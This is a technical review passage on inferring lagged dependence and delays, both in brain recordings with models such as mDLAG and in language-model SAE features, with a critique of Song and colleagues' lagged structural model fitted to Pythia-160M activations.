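| System | Correlation of 1 and 2 at lag 2 | Correlation of 2 and 3 at lag 3 | Correlation of 1 and 3 at lag 5 | Change in unit 3 after raising unit 2 by 1 |
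|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, delays 0, 2, 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chain 1→2→3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Chain plus edge 1→3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

One could try to isolate unit 2's private noise by subtracting the part of unit 2 that unit 1 predicts. In the chain, the remainder has a correlation of 0.48 with unit 3. In the factor model, this correlation would ideally be zero, but it is 0.27 because unit 1 is a noisy copy of f, so the subtraction leaves some of f behind. Using more units leaves less of f behind. If 98 other units follow the same factor with the same amount of noise, shifting each by its own lag and averaging them estimates f with an error variance of 0.0026. Subtracting that average from unit 2 leaves almost only private noise.

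### How many delays there are, and which ones data can fix

With 100 units and one factor there are 100 lags. But adding a step to every lag and moving the factor one step earlier leaves the recordings unchanged, so one lag is arbitrary and 99 are free. The same 100 units have 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible directed edges, each with a lag of its own. Even five factors need only 495 free lags. (The spiking networks of Queant and colleagues are a case in between, since in their basic form the delay belongs to the sending neuron.)

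The factor model needs fewer delays because it allows fewer patterns of lags. With one factor, the lag from unit 1 to unit 3 must equal the lag from 1 to 2 plus the lag from 2 to 3, and if unit 1 leads unit 2, then unit 2 cannot also lead unit 1. The edge model allows an indirect path from 1 to 3 with a total lag of 5 alongside a direct edge with a lag of 1, a pattern attention heads could easily produce. It also allows feedback, which a factor model can represent only with at least two factors that reach the units in opposite orders. If the measured lags violate the sum by more than their estimation error, a single factor cannot be the whole explanation. Lags that satisfy it could still come from a chain of edges.

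Here, a delay is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to the common shift. This depends on how the factor changes over time. A constant factor looks the same at every shift, so its delays are not identifiable. If a factor repeats exactly every 12 steps, a delay of 2 is indistinguishable from a delay of 14 or a lead of 10. A slowly changing factor has identifiable delays, but a small shift barely alters the recordings, so estimating the delays takes a lot of data.

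Zhang and colleagues estimate the lags but not the loadings or the factors. They cut every series into overlapping windows and cluster similar windows. If a window that starts at step 10 in one series shares a cluster with a window that starts at step 12 in another, the pair gives a lag of 2. The final estimate is the mode or median of these lags over all clusters. They tested the method on synthetic series, US shares, exchange-traded funds, futures and carbon dioxide emissions. They concentrated on series that each follow a single factor and left mixtures of factors for later work. In a language model, series usually mix several factors because of superposition.

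### Delayed latents across groups

Delayed latents across groups (DLAG) is a lagged factor model for brain recordings in which the units form two groups, such as the neurons of two brain areas. Each factor has one delay per group, which applies to every unit in that group. According to Gokcen, one of its developers, DLAG separates activity within an area from activity that spans both areas, then uses the sign of the delay to divide the activity spanning both areas into feedforward and feedback signals. *Uncovering motifs of concurrent signaling across multiple neuronal populations* (Gokcen, Jasper and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any number of groups, under the name mDLAG.

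For group m the model is

yᵐ(t) = Cᵐ xᵐ(t) + dᵐ + noise,

where yᵐ(t) lists the recorded activity of the group's units, xᵐ(t) contains the group's own copy of each factor, Cᵐ is the table of loadings, and dᵐ gives each unit's mean. The noise is independent from unit to unit, so the factors have to account for anything that the units have in common.

The delays enter through the relation between one group's copy of a factor and another's. mDLAG treats each factor as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, defined by the covariance between the curve's values at any two times. For a given factor, the covariance between its value in group a at time t₁ and its value in group b at time t₂ is

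k(t₁, t₂) = (1 − σ²) exp(−Δ² / 2ℓ²), plus σ² if Δ = 0,

with Δ = (t₂ − D_b) − (t₁ − D_a).

D_a and D_b are the factor's delays in the two groups. The timescale ℓ is large for a factor that changes slowly, and σ² is fixed at 0.001. The covariance is largest when Δ is zero, that is, when t₂ − t₁ equals D_b − D_a, so group b's copy of the factor behaves like group a's copy shifted by that amount.

Only differences between delays matter, so one group serves as the reference and has a delay of zero for every factor. A positive delay in another group means that group follows the reference group. Delays can take any value, including fractions of the sampling interval.

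Automatic relevance determination is then used to find which groups each factor loads on. Every factor starts with loadings on all the groups. The loadings of factor j on group m have a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/αⱼᵐ, and the fitting procedure learns αⱼᵐ. If the factor explains little of the group's activity, αⱼᵐ grows and the loadings shrink towards zero. A factor is private if it has loadings left in only one group and shared if it has them in several.

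DLAG lacks this step, so users must specify the number of shared and private factors in advance. *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices* dealt with this by fitting every combination of two to six shared factors and two to six private factors per area. It also discarded shared factors whose delay did not converge within 10,000 iterations or reached the 200-millisecond limit in either direction.

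mDLAG estimates all its unknowns together. The exact distribution of the factors, loadings, means and noise levels given the data is too complicated to compute, so mDLAG uses variational inference. It approximates that distribution by a product of simpler ones and updates these one at a time, and each update raises a lower bound on the log probability of the data. The same loop fits the delays and timescales, but it finds only a single best value for each, with no measure of uncertainty. To see how stable a delay is, Gokcen and colleagues suggest refitting the model on subsets of the trials or neurons.

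### What the simulations tested

Gokcen and colleagues generated data for three groups of ten neurons with seven factors, one for every possible combination of groups. Each neuron's private noise was ten times as strong as the signal from the factors. They simulated 100 trials of 500 milliseconds, sampled every 20 milliseconds, with delays between 5 and 50 milliseconds. The fit started with ten factors and reduced them to the correct seven. The estimated delays had a mean error of 1.14 milliseconds, well below the sampling interval, though the error on the longest one was about 3 milliseconds. Without automatic relevance determination, the fit also gave seven factors, but most of the loadings were non-zero, so it was hard to see which groups each factor connected.

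In another simulation, two signals crossed the same three groups in opposite directions, with a 15-millisecond delay between successive groups. With 1,000 trials and low noise, mDLAG separated the signals and estimated the delays with a mean error of 0.16 milliseconds. Group factor analysis, which has shared and private factors but no delays, returned two mixtures of the signals. Two factors without time structure can always be replaced by two combinations of them if the loadings change to compensate. Different delays prevent this substitution, because a combination of the two factors in one group is not a shifted copy of the same combination in another.

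Both datasets came from mDLAG's own equations for how factors produce activity, so the tests show how well the fitting works when the model is correct. The mDLAG paper describes the signals in the second simulation as propagating from A to B to C and back, but in the equations every group receives a time-shifted copy of a factor, so noise private to B never reaches C. The test therefore does not show whether mDLAG can detect a relay between groups.

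The researchers recorded three visual areas, V1, V2 and V3d, in anaesthetised macaques and found a factor that appeared first in V3d, 2 milliseconds later in V2 and another 4 milliseconds later in V1. V3d might pass a signal to V2, which passes it on to V1. V3d might also drive both areas directly, with delays of 2 and 6 milliseconds, or an unrecorded area might drive all three. The researchers acknowledge that the factor's delays cannot distinguish these possibilities, and they propose interventions to narrow them down.

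The delays themselves also warrant caution. The same factor had a timescale of 132 milliseconds, against a delay of 6 milliseconds between V3d and V1. In the covariance formula, a 6-millisecond shift lowers the covariance at equal times by about 0.1% and changes the curve by less than 3% of its peak height at any point. The delay is also shorter than the 20-millisecond bins in which spikes were counted. With enough trials, such a small shift can be real and measurable, but the sign of the delay, which gives the direction of the signal, depends on a slight difference between curves.

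The inferred factors have another limitation in Granger tests. *Prioritized nonlinear modeling of shared dynamics across neural populations* points out, in a comparison on neural data, that DLAG estimates a factor's value at time t from the whole trial, including activity after t. The factor's estimated past values therefore contain information about the future, and they may appear to predict a unit's activity only because they were estimated partly from that activity.

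Neuroscientists have since applied mDLAG to many brain areas at once. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* used 20 shared factors on recordings from a licking task and included only areas with at least 20 recorded neurons. For the full lick sequence, it first stretched and compressed the recordings in time to align the trials. This also distorted the delays, so they are not in ordinary milliseconds.

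### Delays that change over time

mDLAG gives each factor one delay per group for the entire experiment. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Region Markovian Gaussian Process*, allowed the delays to switch between a small number of states. They measured delay as a shift in the phase of an oscillation, which leaves it ambiguous by whole periods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time-Varying Multi-Region Brain Communications via Scalable Markovian Gaussian Processes*, went further with the Adaptive Delay Model, which has a separate delay for every time step.

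The model starts from DLAG's covariance formula and converts it into an autoregression on a factor's copies in the different regions,

x(t) = A₁ x(t−1) + … + A_P x(t−P) + noise,

where x(t) lists those copies and P is small, at 4 or 5 in the experiments with recordings. The coefficients are those of a least-squares regression, with the covariances from the formula in place of covariances measured in data. Once the model is in this form, the researchers can use a different delay, and so a different set of coefficients, at each step. They keep the timescale constant to reduce the risk of mistaking changes in the signal for changes in its delay.

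The coefficients of this autoregression are not edges between regions, although it resembles a lagged-edge model. An entry of A₁ that leads from one region to another can be non-zero even if both regions only receive the same outside signal. The conversion is meant to reduce computing time. According to Li and colleagues, the computing time of DLAG and mDLAG grows with the cube of the number of time steps, while that of the Adaptive Delay Model grows linearly, or logarithmically on parallel hardware.

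Their main synthetic test had two regions of 50 neurons, 120 trials and 200 time bins. One shared factor had a delay of 5 bins, which fell to 1 between bins 30 and 70. Another went in the opposite direction, with a delay of −5 that became −1 between bins 130 and 170. The model recovered both patterns. In a harder test with up to five regions, the error in the size of the delays grew with the number of regions, but the estimates still rose and fell with the true values. On recordings from two visual areas of a monkey, the model gave held-out data a higher likelihood than DLAG did, and on five visual areas of a mouse it did better than mDLAG. A higher likelihood means the model describes the activity better, but it does not confirm the delays, which had no ground truth.

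The researchers read a short delay as strong communication and a very long one as little or none. In their synthetic test, a change in delay from 5 to 1 represents a region that suddenly begins to transmit. This interpretation would fail in a transformer, where a head can copy a token from 50 positions back at full strength. It may also fail for brains, because the model's loadings stay fixed throughout the trial. The model therefore has no separate parameter for a connection that strengthens without becoming faster, and the fit might express that change as a shorter delay.

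### Estimating the delay of an edge

The direct way to find edge delays is to fit a coefficient Aᵢⱼ(τ) for every pair of units at every lag up to some maximum. For 100 units and ten lags, this gives 99,000 coefficients, not counting the effects of units on themselves. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values sets most of them to zero, and the lag of an edge is the one at which its coefficient remains nonzero. Song and colleagues fitted lagged edges of this kind between language-model features, and neural networks can select lags in a similar way without assuming linearity. The estimated lag is least reliable when the source unit's activation changes slowly, because its values at neighbouring lags are then nearly identical and the penalty can easily keep lag 4 when the true lag is 5.

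A cheaper method is to look for the delay first and the strength second. Capone, Filosa and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Synaptic Structure in Presence of Neural Interaction Time Scales*, developed this for spiking neurons after a simpler model had failed. The simpler model, the kinetic Ising model, divides time into bins of width dt and sets the probability that neuron i fires in the next bin to

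e^H / (1 + e^H), with H = hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t).

Sⱼ(t) is 1 if neuron j fires in the current bin and 0 otherwise, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link, and hᵢ sets neuron i's baseline tendency to fire. Every influence must take exactly one bin.

They tested this model on a simulated network of 50 neurons with 30% of the possible links present. All the links were excitatory, meaning that a spike in the source makes the target more likely to fire, and all had a delay of 3 milliseconds. With 3-millisecond bins, the fitted strengths separated connected from unconnected pairs essentially perfectly. With 10-millisecond bins, the separation was poor. With 1-millisecond bins, the fitted strengths of the links were negative, as if the links were inhibitory.

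The sign changes because a source neuron that has just fired was probably silent for some milliseconds beforehand. For the next 3 milliseconds, its target therefore lacks the input that spikes during that silence would have supplied, and fires slightly less than usual. A model that predicts only 1 millisecond ahead associates the source's spike with this reduced firing and fits a negative strength.

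The same error can occur without spikes. Suppose y(t) = s(t−2) + noise, where s has variance 1, and the fitted model includes only s(t−1). The fitted coefficient is then the correlation between successive values of s. If this correlation is −0.3, an excitatory edge of strength 1 and lag 2 appears as an inhibitory edge of strength 0.3 and lag 1. If it is 0.5, the sign is correct but the lag is still wrong. A language-model feature that responds to full stops would tend to have a negative correlation, because one full stop rarely comes right after another.

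A better bin width would not have solved the problem in general. When Capone and colleagues gave the links delays ranging up to 20 milliseconds, every width they tried gave poor results. With bins of 7 milliseconds, the fitted strength of equally strong links was highest at a delay of 7 milliseconds and most negative at 14, so whether a link looked excitatory or inhibitory depended on its delay.

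Their two-step method replaces Sⱼ(t) in the formula for H with Sⱼ(t − δᵢⱼ), where each pair has its own delay δᵢⱼ. They first set δᵢⱼ to the lag at which the correlation between source and target has the largest absolute value. They then hold the delays fixed and solve linear equations for the strengths. In a simulated network of 25 excitatory and 25 inhibitory neurons, with delays from 1 to 20 milliseconds and 500 seconds of recording, the estimated delays of real links closely matched the true ones. Their estimated strengths had the correct signs and barely overlapped with those of unconnected pairs.

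Every pair has a largest correlation, even if there is no link, so choosing that value made the unconnected pairs form two humps, one on either side of zero, instead of a cluster at zero. A threshold for accepting an edge has to allow for the number of lags searched. The humps should move towards zero as recordings get longer, but the recordings may have to be long. In another simulated spiking network, *Inferring the temporal evolution of synaptic weights from dynamic functional connectivity* needed 180 minutes of recording before the sign of the correlation reliably distinguished excitatory from inhibitory links.

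In the three-unit example, the second step removes the chain's indirect link but not the false edges produced by a hidden factor. In the chain, the first step finds peaks for all three pairs, at lags 2, 3 and 5. Regressing unit 3 on the other two at those lags then gives unit 2 a strength of 0.8 and unit 1 a strength of zero. When a hidden factor drives all three units, the same regression gives each a strength of 0.44, and the result is three false edges. The same problem arises with neurons. *The monosynaptic inference problem* (Saccomano, Pena and colleagues, 2020) notes that sharp correlation peaks at short delays can also occur between unconnected neurons that systematically fire close together.

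Capone and colleagues found something similar in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons that fired in collective bursts. Using about 11 hours of activity from the 50 most active neurons, they still estimated the delays of real links accurately, with an R² of 0.976. But the estimated strengths were far too high, and those of connected and unconnected pairs overlapped widely. The strength estimates improved greatly when they used only the quiet periods between bursts, from just two hours of activity. A correct delay is therefore of limited use without knowing which pairs are connected.

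### What a trained network would require

The studies of DLAG, mDLAG, the Adaptive Delay Model and the two-step method used brain recordings and simulated data, not trained artificial networks. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys these factor models as methods for neuroscience and lists identifying causal links as an open problem. The closest test on artificial networks is in *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, MR-LFADS, outperformed existing ones on dozens of simulated multi-region networks trained to perform tasks, but it is a neural-network model of communication rather than a delayed factor model. Of the approaches in this section, only the table of lagged edges has been used on a language model's features.

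Lagged factors naturally describe a transformer that reads fixed text, because only a common driver can make one unit's past predict another unit in the same layer. A factor model can represent the resulting correlation directly, while an edge model must either leave it unexplained or include a false edge.

Fitting mDLAG would still require several changes. Layers could not serve as its groups, because mDLAG allows a factor only one delay per group, and heads in one layer can copy from different distances. Each head could instead be its own group, with the entries of its output vector as the units.

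The covariance formula is also poorly suited to token data. It describes smooth curves, while a feature often fires on a single token and is silent on the next. Shortening the timescale to 0.3 tokens makes neighbouring values nearly independent, but then a delay that is wrong by one token gives a covariance of only 0.4% of the maximum. A procedure that adjusts the delay in small steps would have almost no gradient to follow, so a search over whole-number lags would work better. Computing time is another obstacle. A text of 500 tokens has 20 times as many steps as the simulated trials of 25, and computation grows with the cube of the number of steps, so each fit would take 8,000 times as much.

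The Adaptive Delay Model lets the delay change over time, but it uses the same sequence of delays for every trial. That makes sense if an animal sees a stimulus at the same moment each time, but the 40th token of one document has no particular relation to the 40th token of another. To model attention, which can reach back a different distance at every token, the delay would have to depend on the content of the text instead of the position.

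A spiking network with trained delays, like those of Queant and colleagues, is the obvious starting point for the two-step method, since every estimated delay could be compared with the trained one. The recordings would have to be long. Capone and colleagues used 500 seconds, which at 50 spikes per second amounts to about 25,000 spikes per neuron.

Whichever model they fit, experimenters can distinguish a common factor from a chain in a trained network with a test that brain recordings do not allow. They can add a small random number to unit 2 at every step, which supplies the private noise, and check whether the same numbers appear in unit 3 three steps later. In the three-unit example, the numbers appear at 0.8 times their original size if there is a chain and do not appear if there is only a common factor. Adding independent noise to all 100 units in one long run would test all 9,900 directed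 pairs at every lag, provided the noise is too weak to disrupt the network's normal behaviour.

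## A lagged structural model fitted to language-model activations

The table of lagged edges between language-model features comes from Song and colleagues, whose work is the most direct attempt to infer a lag graph from a trained language model's activations. In their main experiments, their model learns features and edges together instead of fitting edges to the features of a finished SAE. The way features follow one another in a text can therefore affect which features their model finds.

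### Features, lagged edges and same-token edges

The model has one equation for the activations of a layer and one for the features:

x(t) = A z(t),
z(t) = B₁ z(t−1) + … + B₂₀ z(t−20) + M z(t) + ε(t).

Here x(t) holds the layer's activations at token t, z(t) holds the features, and each column of A is a feature's direction. Entry (i, j) of B_τ is the strength of the edge from feature j to feature i at a lag of τ tokens, and it is the same at every position in every text. M holds the lag-0 edges, which connect features at the same token and may not form loops. The noise term ε(t) adds a random contribution to each feature, independent across features and tokens.

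The paper's smallest test has three features and one lag. Feature 1 receives the sum of 0.4 times its own previous value and 0.6 times feature 2's, while features 2 and 3 carry over their previous values in full. Within a token, feature 1 adds 0.2 of its value to feature 2, and feature 2 adds 0.2 of its value to feature 3.

The model is linear, although attention and neurons are not. Song and colleagues defend linearity as a first approximation. They also argue that nonlinear models of this kind need Jacobians, which take too much computation for thousands of features.

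### The three loss terms

Training minimises

reconstruction error + α × noise + β × edge strength,

with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 in the main fit. The reconstruction error is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

To get the noise, the model rearranges its second equation,

ε̂(t) = z(t) − M z(t) − B₁ z(t−1) − … − B₂₀ z(t−20),

and adds up the absolute values. A low total means that the edges account for most of what the features do. Absolute values correspond to noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Gaussian noise would not work here. If several independent Gaussian signals have the same variance, any rotation of them is again a set of independent Gaussian signals, so the data could not show which directions are the features.

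The last term, the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients in B and M, is meant to remove redundant edges.

No term fixes the scale of the features. Halving every feature and doubling the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the noise term, so something else in the training, such as weight decay, has to stop the features from shrinking. The scale also affects the coefficients. Doubling the values of feature j halves the coefficients on edges leaving it for other features and doubles those on edges entering it from other features. A coefficient of 0.99 therefore indicates a stronger edge than one of 0.81 only if the features are on a common scale.

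### Assumptions behind the identifiability result

Song and colleagues give conditions under which unlimited data would determine the features, up to their order and scale, and the edges between them. They adapt this result from earlier work on nonlinear models, state it for a single lag, and extend it to several lags.

One condition is that the features have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere, so every combination of feature values must be possible, and similar combinations must be about equally likely. Language-model features violate this condition. The fit to real activations applies a TopK filter, which keeps only the largest features at each token and sets the others to exactly zero, so most combinations of values never occur. Strictly speaking, even the synthetic data violate the condition, because the Laplace density has a corner at zero.

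The theorem also requires that, as a feature's value at one token changes, the joint distribution of all the features at the next three tokens changes shape in at least 4n independent ways, where n is the number of features, plus one for every link between them. For 3,072 features, that is more than 12,288 ways. The theorem measures these changes by second and third derivatives of the log density. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, these derivatives do not depend on the earlier value, and with Laplace noise they are zero except at the corners of the log density, so neither kind of noise satisfies the condition. The case for Laplace noise has to come from the older theory of independent component analysis, which recovers independent signals from linear mixtures if the signals are not Gaussian.

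A sparsity condition restricts the links between features over three successive tokens, where two features are linked if they remain dependent once all the others are known. No feature may have a neighbour that is linked to all of that feature's other neighbours. A feature with only one neighbour automatically violates this condition, because it has no other neighbours to check. For example, a feature for full dates violates it if its only link is to a feature for months. The condition is likely to fail often in a large dictionary, which tends to contain a general feature alongside more specific versions of it.

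Determining the edges as well as the features requires that any two features joined by a same-token edge have different sets of lagged sources. This condition is doubtful for one of the paper's examples, an edge between a feature for volume numbers in legal citations and a feature for volume numbers with a series index, because the same earlier words would seem to predict both.

The model also requires that the activations determine the features. That is easy if there are as many features as activations, but the main fit has 3,072 features and only 768 activations. Song and colleagues rely on results on sparse dictionaries, which show that one can recover more features than dimensions if few are active at once. But the theorem also requires a smooth, positive density, which the features cannot have if most of them are exactly zero at most tokens.

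Independent noise is the most doubtful assumption for a language model. Each new token adds information that earlier tokens did not contain, and it activates many features together. The noise terms of those features are then dependent, and the fitted model can only represent this dependence through M, as if the features influenced one another.

### Same-token edges depend on the preference for sparsity

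The split between M and B is less secure than the theorem suggests. In the three-feature example, replace feature 2 by feature 2 minus 0.2 times feature 1, and feature 3 by feature 3 minus 0.2 times feature 2. The new features need no same-token edges. Their lagged matrix is

0.52, 0.60, 0
0.20, 1.00, 0
0.04, 0.20, 1.00,

where each row lists the coefficients into one feature. This version has exactly the same noise and reconstructs the activations equally well. The only reason to prefer the original is that it has six non-zero coefficients instead of seven.

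The same substitution works for any M, so even unlimited data cannot show that same-token edges exist unless sparse graphs are preferred. A penalty on absolute values is an imperfect substitute for counting edges. With equal weights on M and B, the penalty is slightly lower for the original graph (3.40) than for the version without same-token edges (3.56). But in this test Song and colleagues state a weight of 0.001 for M and 0.00000001 for B. The penalty is then about 0.0004 for the original and 0.00000004 for the version without same-token edges, so the loss is lower for the wrong graph. They still report a close match to the true M, which some other part of the training procedure must explain.

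### Synthetic tests

For the three-feature test, the researchers generated about 51 million samples and mixed the features with a random 3 × 3 matrix. The fitted B and M closely resembled the true ones. M was somewhat easier to recover because the researchers restricted same-token edges to run from lower-numbered to higher-numbered features, as all the true ones did.

A larger test used 128 to 1,024 features, with 50 million samples at each size. One lagged coefficient in ten was non-zero, and the same-token edges formed a chain of strength 0.5. The mean correlation between the true and recovered features stayed at about 0.9. This score measures only how well the model recovered the features, and there is no score for the edges at these sizes. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of a feature's variance unaccounted for (1 − 0.9²), which is enough for one feature to partly stand in for another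 and acquire a false edge.

Every synthetic sequence was two steps long, so the tests cover only edges of lag 1. The synthetic features were also rarely zero and equal in number to the activations. The language-model fit has 20 lags, mostly inactive features, and four times as many features as activations, and no synthetic test combines these conditions.

### Legal text, XML and email

Song and colleagues next looked for known relations in real text. They collected legal passages that start with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED", XML files in which tags follow an encoding label, and emails in which a word such as "Subject" or "Thanks" follows a line of dashes. For each type, they also collected texts without the relation.

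They then chose the pair of features that fired at the right places in the first collection but not in the second. The score is the coefficient between the two features divided by the standard deviation of all lagged coefficients. For comparison, they trained a standard SAE and regressed its features on their own earlier values.

| Method | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model of features and edges | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |
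| SAE plus regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

A matrix can score highly just because it is sparse, so the large differences may not mean that the edges are more accurate. If one coefficient in 400 has the value b and the rest are zero, the standard deviation of the coefficients is 0.05b. Every non-zero coefficient then scores 20, however small b is and whether or not the edge is right. Song and colleagues mention no penalty for the comparison regression, and without one, a regression gives almost every pair a non-zero coefficient.

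It is less clear whether the penalty made B sparse. The reported size of the lagged coefficients rose from 0.0003 with no penalty to 0.0007 at the chosen β and 0.0053 at the largest β tested. The paper interprets the last figure as a sign that a strong penalty disrupts training. The higher scores may therefore come from the features the joint model learned rather than from the penalty. Fitting the same penalised regression to SAE features, or scoring by the rank of the right coefficient among all the others, would help to settle this.

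The scores also come from matrices that combine all the lags by taking the largest coefficient for each pair. The largest of 20 random numbers is usually positive. If the coefficients were pure Gaussian noise, the average entry of the combined matrix would score 3.6, more than the 2.66 for email. The score therefore has no natural zero point, though this does not show that the email result is noise, because real coefficients are not Gaussian. The appendix also gives a different comparison with the SAE baseline, 20.02 against 2.39, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 37 on legal text to a factor of 8.

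### The edges found in Pythia-160M

The main fit used Pythia-160M's activations on 50 million tokens from the Pile. Song and colleagues had to change the standard training software because it shuffles activations before use, and a lagged model needs them in order. Although the model also learned edges, its features did about as well as those of ordinary SAEs on a benchmark of reconstruction and interpretability.

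With 3,072 features and 20 lags, the model has 3,072 × 3,072 × 20, or about 189 million, lagged coefficients. Each target has 61,440 of them, far fewer than the number of tokens, so there are enough equations but too few relevant events. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens fires 5,000 times in the corpus, and two such features, if unrelated, would coincide at a given lag only about 0.5 times. A coefficient between rare features can therefore depend on a few passages, and with 189 million candidates, some will be large by chance.

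To interpret the result, the researchers took the 100 largest entries of a matrix, ran 10,000 texts through the model, and labelled each feature by the tokens that activated it strongly. The strongest lagged edge they list, with a coefficient of 0.99, runs from words about official life, such as "senate" and "military", to verbs such as "deny" and "sign". Another, with a coefficient of 0.81, runs from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. The same-token edges are weaker, at 0.23 between the two citation features and 0.02 from months to full dates.

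Some of the labels depend on the example. In one table, feature 1657 stands for official vocabulary and feature 1124 for adjectives in formal writing, with an edge from 1657 to 1124. In another, 1124 stands for a text-encoding label and 1657 for document tags, with an edge from 1124 to 1657. If both tables describe the same dictionary, these features respond to several unrelated things and influence each other, and a single phrase cannot describe either edge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's interpretation may vary from case to case.

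The direction of the same-token edges is also doubtful, because all eight that the paper lists run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one. A fixed ordering like the one in the synthetic tests would produce the same pattern. Training could have assigned concepts to numbers in a way that matches the true direction, but the listed edges are no evidence that it did.

Taking the largest coefficient over 20 lags also discards the delay. The resulting graph shows only that one feature tends to follow another within 20 tokens, so it is not a lag graph, although one could be built from the fitted matrices B₁ to B₂₀. A plain maximum also loses negative edges. If feature j suppresses feature i three tokens later and has no other effect on it, the largest coefficient is zero.

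In the case of nationality, a grammatical relation should produce a large coefficient at a lag of one or two words and little beyond that, because the noun in "Japanese literature" comes directly after the adjective. Song and colleagues instead report that the coefficients contribute consistently across the whole 20-token window, which they take as evidence of a relation with a broad and uncertain span. A simpler explanation is that both features stay more active than usual throughout passages about foreign countries.

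In a further experiment, they kept the features fixed, using five million tokens and 2,034 frequently active features from a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One of the edges ran from function definitions to variable definitions in computer code. They also tried lags of up to 100, grouped into bins, in Pythia-160M and found relations such as "seek" followed by "opportunity". The paper gives these as examples without scoring them, and it does not check any edge by setting the source feature and observing the target.

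### Edges as a description of text

Such a check would find no effect. The documents in the Pile are fixed text, so turning off the "appeals" feature could not change the "affirmed" feature of the same layer at any later token.

The edges can describe the order of concepts in the text. Courts hear appeals and then affirm judgments, so documents tend to mention the two in that order, and the features respond to the words as they arrive. The edge from the "appeals" feature to the "affirmed" feature is then correct as a prediction, because when the first is active, the second is more likely to fire within the next 20 tokens.

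Part of the relation may still come from the network's own computation. Attention heads can carry information about "appeals" from a lower layer to later positions, where it may strengthen the "affirmed" feature. An experimenter could test this by replacing "appeals" and leaving "affirmed" in place. If the "affirmed" feature weakens, the network uses the earlier word when it processes the later one. If the feature doesn't change, the edge reflects only word patterns in legal writing. The fitted coefficient combines both effects because, in ordinary text, the presence of "appeals" also changes which words come next.

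A description of text has some value for interpretability because it expresses regularities in terms of the model's own features, which can group many different words, and can suggest where to intervene. If "appeals" precedes "affirmed" in the activations, one can ask whether the model uses the first to predict the second when it writes a legal document. The edges also provide a baseline for fits between layers, where real effects are possible but text order also creates dependence.

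One could fit the same lagged model to the words alone to test whether the language model adds anything. An edge that appears just as clearly in a table of word counts reflects a pattern in English and can be found without access to the network.

### How persistence creates lagged edges

Lagged dependence can reflect the persistence of features as well as an order of concepts. A feature persists when it or its direction remains active for some time. The diagonal entries of B, which connect each feature to its own past, can represent this. If each feature persisted independently of the others and the model estimated that persistence accurately, the diagonal entries would account for it and no false edges would arise.

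The trouble starts when features share a persistent source. Let s(t) be a topic signal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive tokens. Two features follow it without delay:

a(t) = s(t) + noise,
b(t) = s(t) + noise,

where each noise term has variance 1. Neither feature comes before the other. Yet a regression of b(t) on a(t−1) and b(t−1) gives both a coefficient of 0.3, because b's own past is only a noisy record of the topic and a's past adds to it. By symmetry there is an equally strong edge from b to a.

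With slower topics and noisier features, the false edges spread over many lags. If the correlation of s is 0.99 and each noise term has variance 10, the coefficient from a to b at lag 20 is still 30% of that at lag 1. Edges in both directions that decline gradually over lags suggest a shared topic, whereas a fixed order such as "appeals" before "affirmed" should give an edge in one direction. The pooled matrix shows whether edges run in both directions, but one can't check it for the decline because it doesn't keep the lags.

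### Persistence in SAE features

Luo and colleagues measured how strongly activations still tilt towards a feature's direction after the feature fires. Their measure is 1 if the tilt is as strong as at the moment of firing and 0 if it has returned to its average. In natural documents it declined as a power law with an exponent of about 0.32 and was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag they tested. In their shuffled text the exponent was about 0.9, and the measure fell to almost zero well before 512 tokens. Much of the dependence at long lags therefore comes from what the sentences of a document have in common.

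Adding past feature activations to the SAE's reconstruction improved it only slightly. In Pythia-160M, activations from one token back removed 0.89% of the remaining error with one type of SAE and 0.61% with another. At a lag of 32 tokens, the reductions were 0.22% and 0.13%. These figures cover only what the SAE had failed to reconstruct from the current token, so they understate how predictable the activations are.

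In another experiment directly relevant to lagged edges between features, Luo and colleagues let each past feature contribute along the directions of eight other features as well as its own, and compared several ways of choosing the eight. Features that often fire within 16 tokens of the past feature gave only a small gain over random features whose directions overlapped with its own to the same degree. The features with the closest directions gave the largest gain, and these mainly refine the contribution along the feature's own direction. The useful past information therefore lay mostly in persistence, not in links between different concepts. However, the experiment linked features that fire near each other in either order, and it again tested leftover reconstruction error, so it could have missed a modest number of real pairs such as "appeals" and "affirmed".

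Another of their experiments shows the effect of a shared topic. They joined passages on examination subjects so that each passage was followed by a new document on either the same subject or a different one. When the subject stayed the same, the usual partners of a feature that had fired in the first passage were more active, up to 256 tokens into the new document. Matched random features showed no difference. No sentence runs across the boundary, so word order within a sentence cannot explain the effect.

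### Autoencoders with a memory

Their Persistent SAE builds this behaviour into the features. Each feature has a momentary activation a(t), which is sparse as usual, and a state

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t),

from which the model reconstructs the activations. It learns a separate λ for every feature. In Pythia-160M the median was about 0.13, so a typical feature retains 13% of its state after one token and less than 2% after two. The slowest features last much longer. One for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B had a λ of 0.918 and took about eight tokens to lose half its state.

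The update is a lagged model whose only edges run from each feature to itself. It could serve as a baseline for Song and colleagues' model. One could first fit the diagonal and then measure how much the remaining 189 million coefficients improve prediction on held-out text. a(t) is the better series to record for inferring edges. The state contains earlier activations by construction, so its past would predict its future even if the momentary activations were independent over time.

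An earlier design, the Temporal SAE, reserves part of its dictionary for slow features, which are trained to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, these slow features made up 20% of the dictionary, and their measured persistence was not clearly different from that of the other features. Series from the slow features pose the same problem as h(t), because the training itself favours dependence between neighbouring tokens.

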